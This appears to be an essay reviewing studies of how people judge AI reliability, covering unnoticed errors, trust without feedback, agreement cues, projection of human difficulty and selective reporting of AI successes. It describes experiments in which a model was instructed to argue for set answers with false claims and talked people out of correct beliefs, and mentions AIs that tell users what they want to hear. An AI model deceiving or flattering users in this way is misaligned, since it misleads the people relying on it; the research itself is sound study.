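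In the re-run, Sonnet 4.6's answers drifted off topic in 0% of exchanges, down from 3.7% for the original answers, and left the conversation stalled in 0.4%, down from 8.3%. Subtler problems remained common. Unstated assumptions fell only from 15.8% to 10.0%, and giving more than the user had asked for rose from 17.2% to 27.9%.

If developers fix conspicuous failures first, users will notice a smaller share of failures as models improve. Suppose a chatbot fails on 10% of requests, and users notice only half of those failures. Developers then eliminate four-fifths of the noticeable failures and none of the others. The failure rate drops from 10% to 6%, but the rate of noticed failures drops from 5% to 1%, so users will think the chatbot has improved more than it has. The evidence that this is happening is weak, because the grading models often disagreed about the subtler problems.

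### Skilled users and visible failures

The earlier comparison of skilled and unskilled users comes from a second study by Potts and Sudhof, who call this skill fluency. The most fluent users had failures in 64% of their conversations, compared with 24% for the least fluent. But only 22% of the most fluent users' failures were invisible, meaning that they passed without comment, compared with 86% for the least fluent. Multiplied together, these rates imply that about 14% of the most fluent users' conversations contained an invisible failure, compared with 21% for the least fluent, even though the least fluent users had far fewer failures overall.

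The fluent users' harder tasks help to explain why they had more failures, but not why those failures were more visible. When Potts and Sudhof held fluency and conversation length constant, each extra point on their five-point scale of task complexity cut the odds of a visible failure by more than a third. Failures seem to be harder to spot in difficult work, so the fluent users' failures should have been less visible. Yet each step up the four-level fluency scale roughly doubled the odds that a failure was visible.

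Much of that association may come from how the study defined its terms. A language model rated users' fluency from their conversations, treating refinement of a request over several turns as a sign of fluency and passive acceptance as a sign of its lack. Telling the AI that its answer is wrong therefore makes a user look more fluent and also makes the failure visible. If an equally knowledgeable user spots the error but fixes it by hand without replying, that user gets a lower fluency rating and the failure counts as invisible.

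Statistical controls cannot separate two measures whose definitions partly overlap. A better test would measure people's skill beforehand and ask them afterwards which answers they believed. Without such a test, the study is good evidence that some users push back much more than others, but weaker evidence that the users who push back more detect a larger share of failures.

### Learning whom to trust

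Testing whether people learn from an AI's failures requires an experiment in which researchers know which answers are wrong and can see what people do next. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments.

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. In one question, they had to choose which is smoother, a billiard ball or a scale model of the Earth of the same size. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

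The advisor was usually a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the last. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right for one group of participants, right half the time for a second group and never right for a third. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer.

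The experiments also varied whether people received ground-truth feedback, which showed them the correct answer from a source other than the AI after each conversation. The table shows how often people adopted the AI's answer in the fifth conversation, depending on its record in the first four.

| Experiment | Feedback | AI always right | AI right half the time | AI never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
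| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (420 students) | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 (420 students) | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 (386 adults online) | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

When people received feedback, they relied much less on an AI that had misled them, but without feedback the AI's record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the AI that had always been wrong did slightly better, though a gap of that size could easily be chance. This experiment is the most convincing of the four because it randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not. The first two took place at different times, so their participants might have differed in other ways.

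The third experiment's percentages are lower because its test was harder for the AI. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. In the third, it was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the AI had to talk them out of a firm, true belief. It still succeeded in more than 40% of conversations when there was no feedback.

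Feedback did not always protect people either. In the first experiment, participants had just watched the AI get four out of four questions wrong, yet 61% of them adopted its next answer. That is clearly more than the 40% or so expected to switch by chance, given how unsure they were of their own answers. In the exit survey, they rated this AI's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7.

Jones and colleagues found that trust started high and fell only when feedback exposed errors. They had expected people to be wary at first and to gain trust in a good advisor. The fourth experiment also used human advisors. In the first conversation, before either kind of advisor had a record, people who disagreed with the advisor switched to its view 83% of the time if it was an AI and 50% if it was a person.

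In another part of the third experiment, the AI only displayed one line stating its answer, without arguing for it. People followed the AI less often, but the pattern was similar. With feedback, 25% followed an AI that had always been right and 6% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. So the AI's skill at arguing does not fully explain why people failed to learn without feedback.

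#### Doubting an answer without doubting the AI

The participants without feedback had some sense that things were going wrong. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when an AI disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was never right. They also said afterwards that the AI that was always right had made fewer incorrect statements. Yet by the fifth conversation they followed both equally.

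Jones and colleagues suggest that people were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable. If that is right, a low detection rate is only part of the problem. A user can suspect an error, reject the answer, and still trust the next one as much as before, because nothing confirmed the suspicion.

#### How far the experiments apply

The questions were hard by design. Participants got about half of them right on their own, no better than guessing between two options, and they were not allowed to look anything up. People who use AI for work they understand have more knowledge to check its answers against. The participants also had only five short conversations in one sitting, with no money at stake, whereas a real user may have hundreds over several months and a strong reason to get things right.

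The AI's behaviour was also unusual, since few products are wrong every time or have instructions to win an argument whatever the truth. The effect on the results is hard to predict. An AI that is always wrong should be easier to catch than one that is occasionally wrong, but an AI that has to defend a false answer may be less convincing than one that is simply mistaken. When GPT-4.5 had to defend a false answer to a puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles every day, it gave up its position in 54% of conversations.

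Finally, the experiments gave participants either immediate, authoritative feedback or none. Real feedback is usually somewhere in between. A programmer finds out within seconds whether the code runs. Someone who follows financial or dietary advice may wait years for a result, and a rejected job application could have failed for many reasons besides the AI's cover letter. People who ask about a historical question or a quarrel with a friend may never learn for certain whether the AI was right. They are closest to the participants who got no feedback, unless they check a random sample of answers.

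### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

People who cannot check whether an AI is right still judge it, partly by whether it agrees with them. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) demonstrated this with simple prediction models before chatbots were common.

In one experiment, 301 people used information about couples from real speed-dating events to predict whether one partner wanted to see the other again. Participants made a prediction, saw the model's prediction, and then gave a final answer. They never learned the correct answers. The first 20 cases were ones people tend to feel confident about, and an earlier study had shown what most people would predict for each.

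Lu and Yin built three models that were all 70% accurate on these cases but agreed with the majority view 100%, 70% or 40% of the time. This was possible because the majority was right on only 14 of the 20 cases. The model that always agreed with the majority was right on the same 14. The model that agreed least was right on all six cases the majority got wrong, but wrong on six others.

In ten further cases, all three models made identical predictions. People who had used the model that agreed with them most were more likely to change their answer to match its prediction, whether right or wrong, than people who had used the model that agreed with them least. They also thought their model was more accurate, even though its predictions had given them almost no new information. The model that agreed least could have corrected all their most common errors.

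Agreement is not a foolish clue in itself. On a question with two options, suppose the user is right with probability u and the AI with probability a, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement rate = u × a + (1 − u) × (1 − a)

A user who is right 90% of the time will agree with a 90% accurate AI on 82% of questions and with a 60% accurate AI on 58%, so agreement helps that user tell the two apart. A user who is right only half the time will agree with an AI on half the questions, however accurate the AI is. The questions in Jones and colleagues' experiments were almost that hard, and the researchers also fixed the AI's rate of agreement at exactly half in the first four conversations, so that agreement carried no information.

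Agreement with the user is a worse clue to an AI's reliability when their errors are not independent. An AI that shares the user's misconceptions, or that tends to tell people what they want to hear, will agree often and seem excellent.

In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after 20 of the 30 cases how accurate the model had been so far, either 50% or 80%. This single number was enough to change people's reliance on the model without feedback on each case. Their reliance now depended mostly on the accuracy figure and no longer on how often the model agreed with them.

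People also check an AI's answer less carefully when it agrees with them. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw an AI's suggestion, in most cases with an explanation, and then chose again. They took about half as long over the second choice when the AI had agreed with them.

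Spillner and colleagues hid a test in one of the explanations, an instruction to choose the wrong option. Of the participants who reached it, 87% missed it. In each of these cases, the AI had just agreed with the participant. An error that a user shares with the AI is therefore doubly hard to find, because the user already believes it and has no reason to read on.

### Long and confident explanations

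People also judge an answer by how well the AI explains it. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) asked participants to read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The questions were either trivia or mostly too specialised for participants to judge from their own knowledge. The models, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, got only 50% to 63% of the questions right because the researchers chose ones on which the models' confidence varied widely.

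Participants overestimated the models' accuracy. In a further experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate.

The models' responses left out useful information about how likely they were to be correct. A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, but users normally never see it. Steyvers and colleagues compared these probabilities with people's estimates of how likely the models' answers were to be correct. UC Irvine (2025), the researchers' university, describes a "calibration gap" between the probabilities and the estimates, and a "discrimination gap" in how well each distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers rewrote the explanations to sound unsure where the model's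 probability was low and sure where it was high.

So wording can mislead users, but it can also help them if it reflects how likely the answer is to be wrong. Length alone and a uniformly confident tone do not reflect this. The models in this study are old, but a user reading a newer model's answer on an unfamiliar subject still has little besides the text to judge it by.

### Whether experience with AI helps

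Spillner and colleagues' data allow a partial test of whether heavy use of AI helps people see through bad explanations, because their 283 participants reported whether they had prior experience with AI. The AI's suggestions were right on 11 of 15 cases. The researchers had fixed the suggestions in advance for some participants, and a simple classifier produced them for others. Participants received no feedback.

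The table shows how often people gave up their first choice when the AI disagreed. A switch was a mistake if the AI was wrong and an improvement if it was right.

| | Switched when the AI was wrong | Switched when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| All participants with AI experience | 32.3% | 47.1% |
| All participants without AI experience | 40.2% | 51.0% |
| With experience, given a text explanation | 36.9% | 51.1% |
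| Without experience, given a text explanation | 73.3% | 76.7% |

Experienced participants were harder to mislead, but they also rejected good advice slightly more often. Being more stubborn would be enough to produce both results. The difference between the two columns measures how well people told good advice from bad. It was about 15 percentage points for experienced participants and 11 for the others, so experience may have improved their judgement a little, as well as making them more resistant to advice.

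The contrast was sharper for text explanations. People without AI experience followed them about three-quarters of the time, almost regardless of whether the AI was right. The text contained the same information as the bar charts other participants saw, yet the bar charts misled experienced participants most often, 59% of the time.

These comparisons are exploratory because Spillner and colleagues designed the study to answer other questions and looked for patterns after finding that people barely read the explanations. Some groups are small, and people with AI experience may differ from the rest in education or in how willing they are to argue with a computer.

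In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more questions on those subjects correctly on their own, but the AI persuaded them just as often as people who rated themselves lower. People who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat better at resisting it.

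## How people generalise from one answer to the next

A user who knows that an answer was right still has to decide what it implies about other questions. This is usually easy when the answer came from a person. Someone who can solve a hard algebra problem can almost certainly add two fractions, because they learned fractions first and the algebra depends on them. People who can answer a hard question can usually answer easier ones in the same subject, and someone who gets an easy question wrong is less likely to get the harder ones right.

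Researchers call AI systems' abilities "jagged" because a system may do well on tasks people find hard and fail on tasks people find easy. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), by Joshua Gans, describes users who get a correct answer to one prompt and a confident but wrong answer to a very similar one. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) traces this unevenness to mental processes that people have and AI systems lack. This difference makes human intuition a poor guide to which abilities go together in an AI system.

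### The human generalisation function

Vafa and colleagues define the *human generalisation function*, b(x | x′, f), as the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing how f answered a different question, x′. The person's belief before seeing any answers is b(x | f), and the difference between the two is how much seeing the answer to x′ changed that belief.

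To measure how people generalise from one answer to the next, the researchers asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to another question, and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard test collections that cover subjects such as law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

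For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change what people expected on the other. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, is unlikely to affect what they expect in arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model during the survey to find pairs that would change people's beliefs, and used more of those. As a result, the data show how people generalise but make it look more common than it is.

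The changes were fairly predictable. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, the best program told them apart 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program given only whether the model had answered x′ correctly scored 60%, and one also given whether the two questions came from the same task scored 69%. Many people therefore seem to respond to the content of the questions in similar ways. The best program also predicted that a wrong answer would change people's beliefs more often than a right one (46% of the time against 32%).

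People can generalise in the same way and still be wrong. After seeing Llama-2 70B, a 2023 model from Meta, calculate an economic quantity correctly, people became more confident that it could do a piece of basic arithmetic, which it got wrong. It also solved a puzzle about three football players swapping positions but failed an almost identical one.

### How a better model can do worse

These mistaken inferences allow a weaker model to beat a stronger one in use. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two models and three kinds of mathematics, and the numbers here are added to their example. Model A answers all the arithmetic questions correctly but none of the calculus. Model B answers all the arithmetic and multivariable calculus questions correctly but none of the single-variable calculus, which people learn before multivariable. A user has 100 questions of each kind.

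A user sees model A fail at calculus and then asks it only arithmetic questions. When model B solves a multivariable calculus problem, the user assumes that it can also solve easier problems and asks it everything.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on a fixed test of all 300 questions | 33% | 67% |
| Questions the user asks | 100 | 300 |
| Correct answers | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 0 | 100 |
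| Failure rate in use | 0% | 33% |

Model B gets every question right that model A does, and 100 more, yet it gives this user far more wrong answers. Whether the user is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses c points, model A scores 100 and model B scores 200 − 100c. Model B is better if c is below 1, as it might be for someone looking for ideas, and worse if c is above 1, as in medicine. A user who knew about model B's weak spot would get 200 correct answers and no wrong ones.

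If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a correct answer does good, asking is worthwhile if the user's confidence that the answer will be correct exceeds c / (1 + c). That threshold is 50% when c is 1 and 99% when c is 99.

Vafa and colleagues used this threshold to compare eight models. Their score rewards high confidence on questions a model gets right and low confidence on questions it gets wrong, with each wrong answer weighted by c. At a threshold of 50%, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest, at 0.466. At 99% the order reversed, with Alpaca at 0.392 and GPT-4 at 0.379.

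The reversal in the data is less dramatic than it sounds. Each score is a share of the maximum possible for that model. At a threshold of 99%, nearly all the weight falls on the wrong answers, so the score roughly measures how much people doubted the model on the questions it got wrong. It does not penalise a model for getting more questions wrong. Estimated confidence in wrong answers was a little over 60% for both GPT-4 and Alpaca. People were slightly more overconfident about each of GPT-4's mistakes, but GPT-4 may still have done less harm in total because it made fewer of them. The beliefs were also predicted by the small language model, not reported by people who had used these eight systems. The reversal is possible, but this is weak evidence that it is common.

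### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) propose that people generalise through *human projection*, judging an AI as they would judge a person. On this account, people treat each answer as evidence of a single underlying ability and assume that what is hard for people is hard for the AI.

A question's difficulty strongly affects how much an answer reveals about a person's ability. Suppose strong students get 99% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while weak students get 80% and 10%. A weak student is then 20 times as likely as a strong one to fail an easy question, but only 2.25 times as likely to fail a hard one. A strong student is six times as likely as a weak one to get a hard question right, but only 1.2 times as likely to get an easy one right. Failures on easy questions and successes on hard ones are therefore the most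 informative results.

The reasoning is sound for students, but it can mislead when difficulty for people and difficulty for the AI differ. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, a person who does not know how hard a task is for an AI uses a mixture:

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection.

They tested the idea with 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test, and defined a question's difficulty as the percentage of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT, using the August 2023 version of GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly. It failed about a fifth of the questions at every level of difficulty, so how hard people found a question barely predicted whether ChatGPT would get it right.

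The 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results gave it about a 90% chance on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, which was too optimistic for the easy ones and too pessimistic for the hard ones. Another 222 participants, who predicted the results of a random person, gave figures of 85% and 30%. Predictions fell less with difficulty for ChatGPT, but much of that difference seems to come from higher expectations overall rather than from people projecting only partially. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the tenth of the second group who were most optimistic about people, predictions fell with difficulty at nearly the same rate as those for ChatGPT.

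Next, participants saw the agent's answer to one easy or hard question and revised their prediction for another hard question. Correct answers raised their estimates more if the question was hard, and wrong answers lowered them more if it was easy. The slopes that Dreyfuss and Raux report imply that a success on one of the hardest questions raised confidence in ChatGPT by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one of the easiest. For failures, the difference was only about 5 points.

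#### Whether people use AI for the right tasks

A second experiment tested whether experience corrects the mistake. The AI got 66% of both easy and hard questions right, while people got 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give the AI only the hard questions. Participants assigned 60 questions, one at a time, to either the AI or a random person and saw whether each answer was correct. They then chose who would answer ten more easy questions and ten more hard ones.

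For 59 participants the AI was "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For another 58 it was a "black box" with no human features.

| | "Morgan" | Black box |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI only the hard questions (best choice) | 55% | 73% |
| Gave the AI everything | 34% | 15% |

Dreyfuss and Raux had predicted this kind of all-or-nothing choice. Someone who believes that a single ability determines how well an AI does on both easy and hard questions, and sees it beat people on the hard ones, will conclude that it beats them on the easy ones too. Making the AI seem less human apparently weakened this belief.

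Chance may account for part of the over-use. With at most 30 easy questions to learn from, participants could easily miss the difference between 78% and 66%, and the mistake lowered their scores by an average of only 1.2 correct answers out of 20. But chance does not explain why "Morgan" led to more over-use than the black box. In an earlier and larger sample, the black box also reduced over-use but did not increase the share of people who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which questions were hard for people, so in the second sample they labelled the questions "grade school" and "high school".

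#### The parenting chatbot

Dreyfuss and Raux extended the idea from difficulty to similarity in an experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer that people have already checked, so when it fails, it usually gives a good answer to the wrong question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, it might explain where in the car to install one or discuss brands of baby food. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

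In one study, 905 parents and expectant parents saw five real exchanges. The first three answers were useful and the last two were not. The last two questions were the same for everyone, but half the participants saw answers that other parents had rated as reasonable misunderstandings, and half saw equally useless answers that parents had rated as less reasonable.

Participants who saw the stranger mistakes lowered their estimates of the chatbot Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than those who saw reasonable mistakes, and their trust in it fell by 75% more. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of articles, 39% of the first group chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the second. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it, though this comparison rests on only about 21 people.

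Both groups were judging the same chatbot, so the difference between their beliefs cannot reflect a difference in its accuracy. The participants' inferences may still have been reasonable, because they knew little about Dewey and bizarre mistakes may well be more common in bad chatbots than in good ones. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias, since human performance is a natural starting point for someone with little information.

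### An experiment that found little effect of difficulty

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people abandoned simple algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, and judged them more harshly than they judged human advisors. This is known as *algorithm aversion*. Other studies have found people relying on algorithms more than on human judgement. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could help explain both results, because it makes people too pessimistic about some tasks and too optimistic about others.

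If projection is strong, people should react worst to errors on easy tasks. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Microsoft Research with 577 American adults. Participants watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. The diagrams ranged from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork or similar complication. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten, either the simplest or the most complex.

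Participants then wrote prompts for new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool draw them, earning 50 cents for each success. Anyone who bid at least as much as a randomly drawn price could use the tool, and paid that price rather than their bid. Under these rules, people who do not mind risk do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth, so a bid of 25 cents implies that they believe the tool will succeed half the time.

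More errors reduced the bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the failed tasks made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy tasks and 25 after errors on hard ones, a gap that could easily be chance.

Two other results point towards projection. Participants rated how useful they found AI in general before and after the experiment, and easy errors lowered these ratings more than hard ones did. This evidence is weak because the difference was significant by the usual standard only when tested in one direction. In the condition with five errors, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after easy errors than after hard ones. Anthis and colleagues found this pattern in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be tested again.

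### Reconciling the experiments

The results conflict less than they appear to. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, a wrong answer to a very easy question lowered beliefs by about 5 percentage points more than a wrong answer to a very hard one. With a 50-cent reward, that difference is worth 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues' estimate has a margin of error of roughly 2 cents either way, so it is compatible with either an effect of that size or no effect. The diagrams probably also varied less in difficulty than the mathematics questions, which ranged from ones almost everyone could do to ones most adults failed.

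The other results participants saw may matter as much. In the mathematics experiment, they saw a single answer before revising their prediction. In the Microsoft experiment, they saw all ten results, so those who watched the tool fail on simple diagrams also watched it succeed on complex ones. Someone who assumes that tasks hard for people are also hard for the tool should be alarmed by the failures and impressed by the successes.

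The invented students show how far these reactions can cancel out. A weak student is 20 times as likely as a strong one to get an easy question wrong, but only 2.25 times as likely to get a hard one wrong. When both answers are considered together, a weak student is about 3.3 times as likely to get the easy question wrong and the hard one right, and about 1.8 times as likely to get the hard question wrong and the easy one right. Most of the contrast between the two failures disappears, even though the observer is still projecting fully.

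Participants also had to write their own prompts, so doubts about their ability to describe a diagram could lower their bids regardless of the errors they had seen. This may be why even the number of errors had only a weak effect on bids. If participants were risk-neutral, the average bids imply an expected success rate of 54% after they had seen the tool succeed nine times out of ten, and 42% after five out of ten. The parents in the Dewey experiment, by contrast, were choosing between two free links, so a slight change in attitude could change which one they chose.

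Anthis and colleagues offer a different explanation, which separates whether a tool's errors match what people expect from how easily people can see the pattern in them. A calculator is nothing like a person, yet people rely on it because they know exactly what it can do. It is odd for a tool to fail on all the simplest diagrams, but the pattern is easy to spot, especially as participants saw the diagrams roughly in order of difficulty. The researchers suggest making the errors random, or linking them to something obscure such as unusual characters in the labels. If they are right, people would then bid less even though the tool failed no more often.

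### When human difficulty is a useful guide

How much harm projection does depends on how closely what is difficult for an AI resembles what is difficult for people. Dreyfuss and Raux found no relationship between the two, but that result comes from one old model and one set of school mathematics questions, and they do not claim that it holds generally.

On longer tasks, difficulty for people and difficulty for AI can be closely related. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated the difficulty of software, machine-learning and professional tasks solely from which AI models succeeded at them, and found that these estimates could be used in place of measurements of how long people need. It estimated that leading models released in 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that would take a person about 1 to 2.5 hours. A user who expects an AI to have more trouble with a day's work than with ten minutes' work is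 therefore projecting human difficulty onto the AI, and is usually right.

Individual tasks can still depart from an average trend, and knowing a task's subject may not help much in predicting how a model will do. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) tested how well models could estimate the probability of outcomes without examples to learn from. Their performance varied widely, even between prediction tasks that used the same dataset. Good results on one question about a set of records therefore gave little assurance of good results on another question about the same records.

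### Learning an uneven system with practice

People might start with the wrong expectations and learn a system's strengths and weaknesses by using it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) tested this under favourable conditions. The 240 participants worked with one simulated AI on three tasks, in random order. The AI was right 30% of the time at spotting grammatical errors, 60% at planning a day's travel and 90% at answering questions about pictures. Participants saw the correct answer after each of the ten rounds per task. Jones and colleagues found that people need this kind of feedback to learn whom to trust.

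Participants carried their opinions of the AI from one task to the next. Those who finished one task 10 points more confident in the AI than others started the next about 3 points more confident, although the tasks had little in common. Biswas and colleagues consider it rational to reset confidence completely between tasks. That standard is strict, because the same system did all three tasks, and a good record on one is some evidence of how it will do on the next. Part of the link may also exist because some participants were more optimistic about AI throughout.

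Within each task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but slowly. The researchers compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose someone thinks an AI is right 70% of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers. One failure should lower their estimate by 0.7/11, or about 6 points. Participants typically moved about half as far as the rule required, which would be 3 points here. The researchers had worked out how firmly each person held their starting belief by asking how a correct or incorrect result would change their mind, so participants seem to have changed their minds less than they had predicted.

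This looks like the opposite of algorithm aversion, in which people stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a few errors. The two can coexist, because a person may lower their estimate of a tool's reliability only slightly and still stop using it. Biswas and colleagues found that the more accurate people believed the AI to be, the more often they let it answer for them.

Practice produced clearer gains in an experiment on machine translation. Han, Balepur and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Users' Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration*, gave 45 people recordings of French speech with English translations by Whisper, OpenAI's speech system. Participants chose which sentences to send to a professional translator, and a separate program then used the resulting text to answer a question. They earned points when the program answered correctly, and lost points for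 missing a critical error and for each sentence they sent. To score well, they had to predict where Whisper had failed.

Over 16 passages, the participants' scores rose on average. People with intermediate French improved fastest, perhaps because the fluent group did well from the start. People with only basic French did not learn to pick out the bad sentences and tended to send more sentences to the translator to be safe. Each group had only 13 to 18 members, and some of the improvement may have come from learning how the scoring worked.

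Participants learned most readily from visible signs of error, such as an incomplete or unnatural sentence. They had the most trouble with errors related to the topic, although Whisper was worse at sport than at science. They became better at recognising a bad translation than at predicting which subjects would produce one, but users need to make such predictions when deciding whether to give a system a new kind of task. The experiment also made failures unusually easy to study, since 11 of the 16 passages contained a translation error serious enough to cause a wrong answer. Someone whose translator fails once in a hundred sentences would have far fewer examples to learn from.

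People seem to find it harder to identify the pattern in an algorithm's behaviour than to use it. Popowski and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, asked people to predict what various algorithms would do. Participants whose idea of the algorithm's goal fully matched the real one were right 97.5% of the time, but in all but one of the conditions most people had a different idea. About 8% of participants were right at least 80% of the time even though their explanation had little or nothing to do with how the algorithm worked.

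## Testimonials, reviews and viral posts

People also judge AI systems by what others tell them. Friends recommend a chatbot, customers rate it in an app store, and strangers post its best and worst answers. Together these reports cover far more tasks than one person could try. But most experiences never reach the public, and the ones that do are not typical.

Several filters stand between an experience and its readers:

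- People who expect a tool to suit them are more likely to try it.
- People whose first attempts fail often quit, as in the hot-stove effect, and so have no later experiences to report.
- Most users post nothing, and the rest choose which experiences to post.
- Someone who made ten attempts may show only the best or the worst.
- Readers spread some posts much further than others.

*Survivorship* is the error caused by missing the people who quit, and *selective reporting* is the error caused by people reporting some results more readily than others. Suppose 1,000 people try an AI tutor, and it helps 600 of them. A month later, 90% of the people it helped still use it, along with 25% of the others, which leaves 540 satisfied users and 100 dissatisfied ones. A survey of every current user would put the tutor's success rate at 84% instead of 60%, purely because of survivorship.

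Now suppose that 5% of the satisfied users and 1% of the dissatisfied ones write a review. There will be 27 favourable reviews and one unfavourable one, so the tutor will look 96% successful. Surveying all current users would correct for selective reporting, but correcting for survivorship would require finding the people who quit.

### The sharing-rate formula

The *sharing rate* is the probability that someone posts an experience of a given kind or tells others about it. Let p be the true success rate, s1 the sharing rate of successes and s0 the sharing rate of failures. Of all experiences, a share p × s1 become reports of success and a share (1 − p) × s0 become reports of failure, so

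apparent success rate = p × s1 / (p × s1 + (1 − p) × s0)

If the sharing rates s1 and s0 are equal, they cancel out and the apparent rate is p, even if only one user in a thousand posts. The error comes from the difference between s1 and s0, and it can go in either direction.

Someone who chooses between AI tools by reading posts about them can pick the less reliable one, because users may share successes and failures at different rates. Suppose one tool succeeds 60% of the time, and its users post about 5% of successes and 1% of failures. Out of 10,000 uses, the 6,000 successes produce 300 posts and the 4,000 failures produce 40, so the tool looks 88% successful. Suppose a second tool succeeds 98% of the time, and its users post about only 0.2% of successes, which they find too ordinary to mention, but 20% of failures. Out of 10,000 uses, the 9,800 successes produce about 20 posts and the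 200 failures produce 40, so this tool looks 33% successful.

Reading more posts doesn't correct the bias. With 100 posts about the first tool, chance would typically move the apparent rate by about 3 percentage points. With 10,000 posts, chance would move it by only 0.3 points, but the apparent rate would still be centered on 88% rather than the true 60%.

Only the ratio of the sharing rates matters, which is easier to see if the formula uses odds:

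apparent odds of success = true odds × s1/s0

A 60% success rate means odds of 1.5 to 1. If people share successes five times as readily as failures, the apparent odds are 7.5 to 1, a success rate of 88%. When one filter follows another, their effects on the odds multiply. In the tutor example, satisfied people were 3.6 times as likely as dissatisfied people to stay and then five times as likely to post, which turned odds of 1.5 to 1 into 27 to 1.

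The formula assumes that users know when the tool has failed, but the experiments on unnoticed errors suggest that they often don't. They may even post a false answer as an impressive one. If users of the 60% tool miss half its failures and share those as readily as real successes, its apparent success rate rises from 88% to 95%.

Which posts readers share also affects how reliable a tool appears. If users of the tool that succeeds 60% of the time are as likely to post about each success as about each failure, but a post about a failure reaches 20 times as many readers, only 7% of the posts that readers see will be about successes.

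### The best of many attempts

A single user can create a similar distortion by leaving out failed attempts that don't seem worth reporting. If a tool succeeds on 20% of tries, a user who makes ten independent tries has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of getting at least one good result to show. A reader who sees a striking image or a working program usually can't tell whether it took one try or ten.

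If a chatbot answers 98% of questions correctly, someone looking for mistakes who asks it 100 independent questions has an 87% chance of finding at least one. If a million users each ask ten questions a day, an absurd mistake that occurs once in 100,000 answers will occur about 100 times a day. That is enough for a steady supply of genuine screenshots that go viral.

Mathematicians have met this problem with the hundreds of open questions that Paul Erdős left. The Decoder's report *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes how Neel Somani used an OpenAI model to solve one of them. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) warned in January that people have little incentive to report failed attempts, and that such reports are less likely to go viral. Tao praised a database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven that records both successes and failures, and shows a success rate of one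 or two per cent.

With more than 600 open Erdős problems, a success rate of 1.5% still produces about nine solutions. If people announce every solution and no failures, the apparent success rate is 100%, whatever the true rate. The solutions are real, and Tao called their number impressively large, but a mathematician can't infer from them how likely the next attempt is to work.

Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". To measure a success rate, they chose 68 problems still open in August 2026 and gave five AI systems one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the other four solved none.

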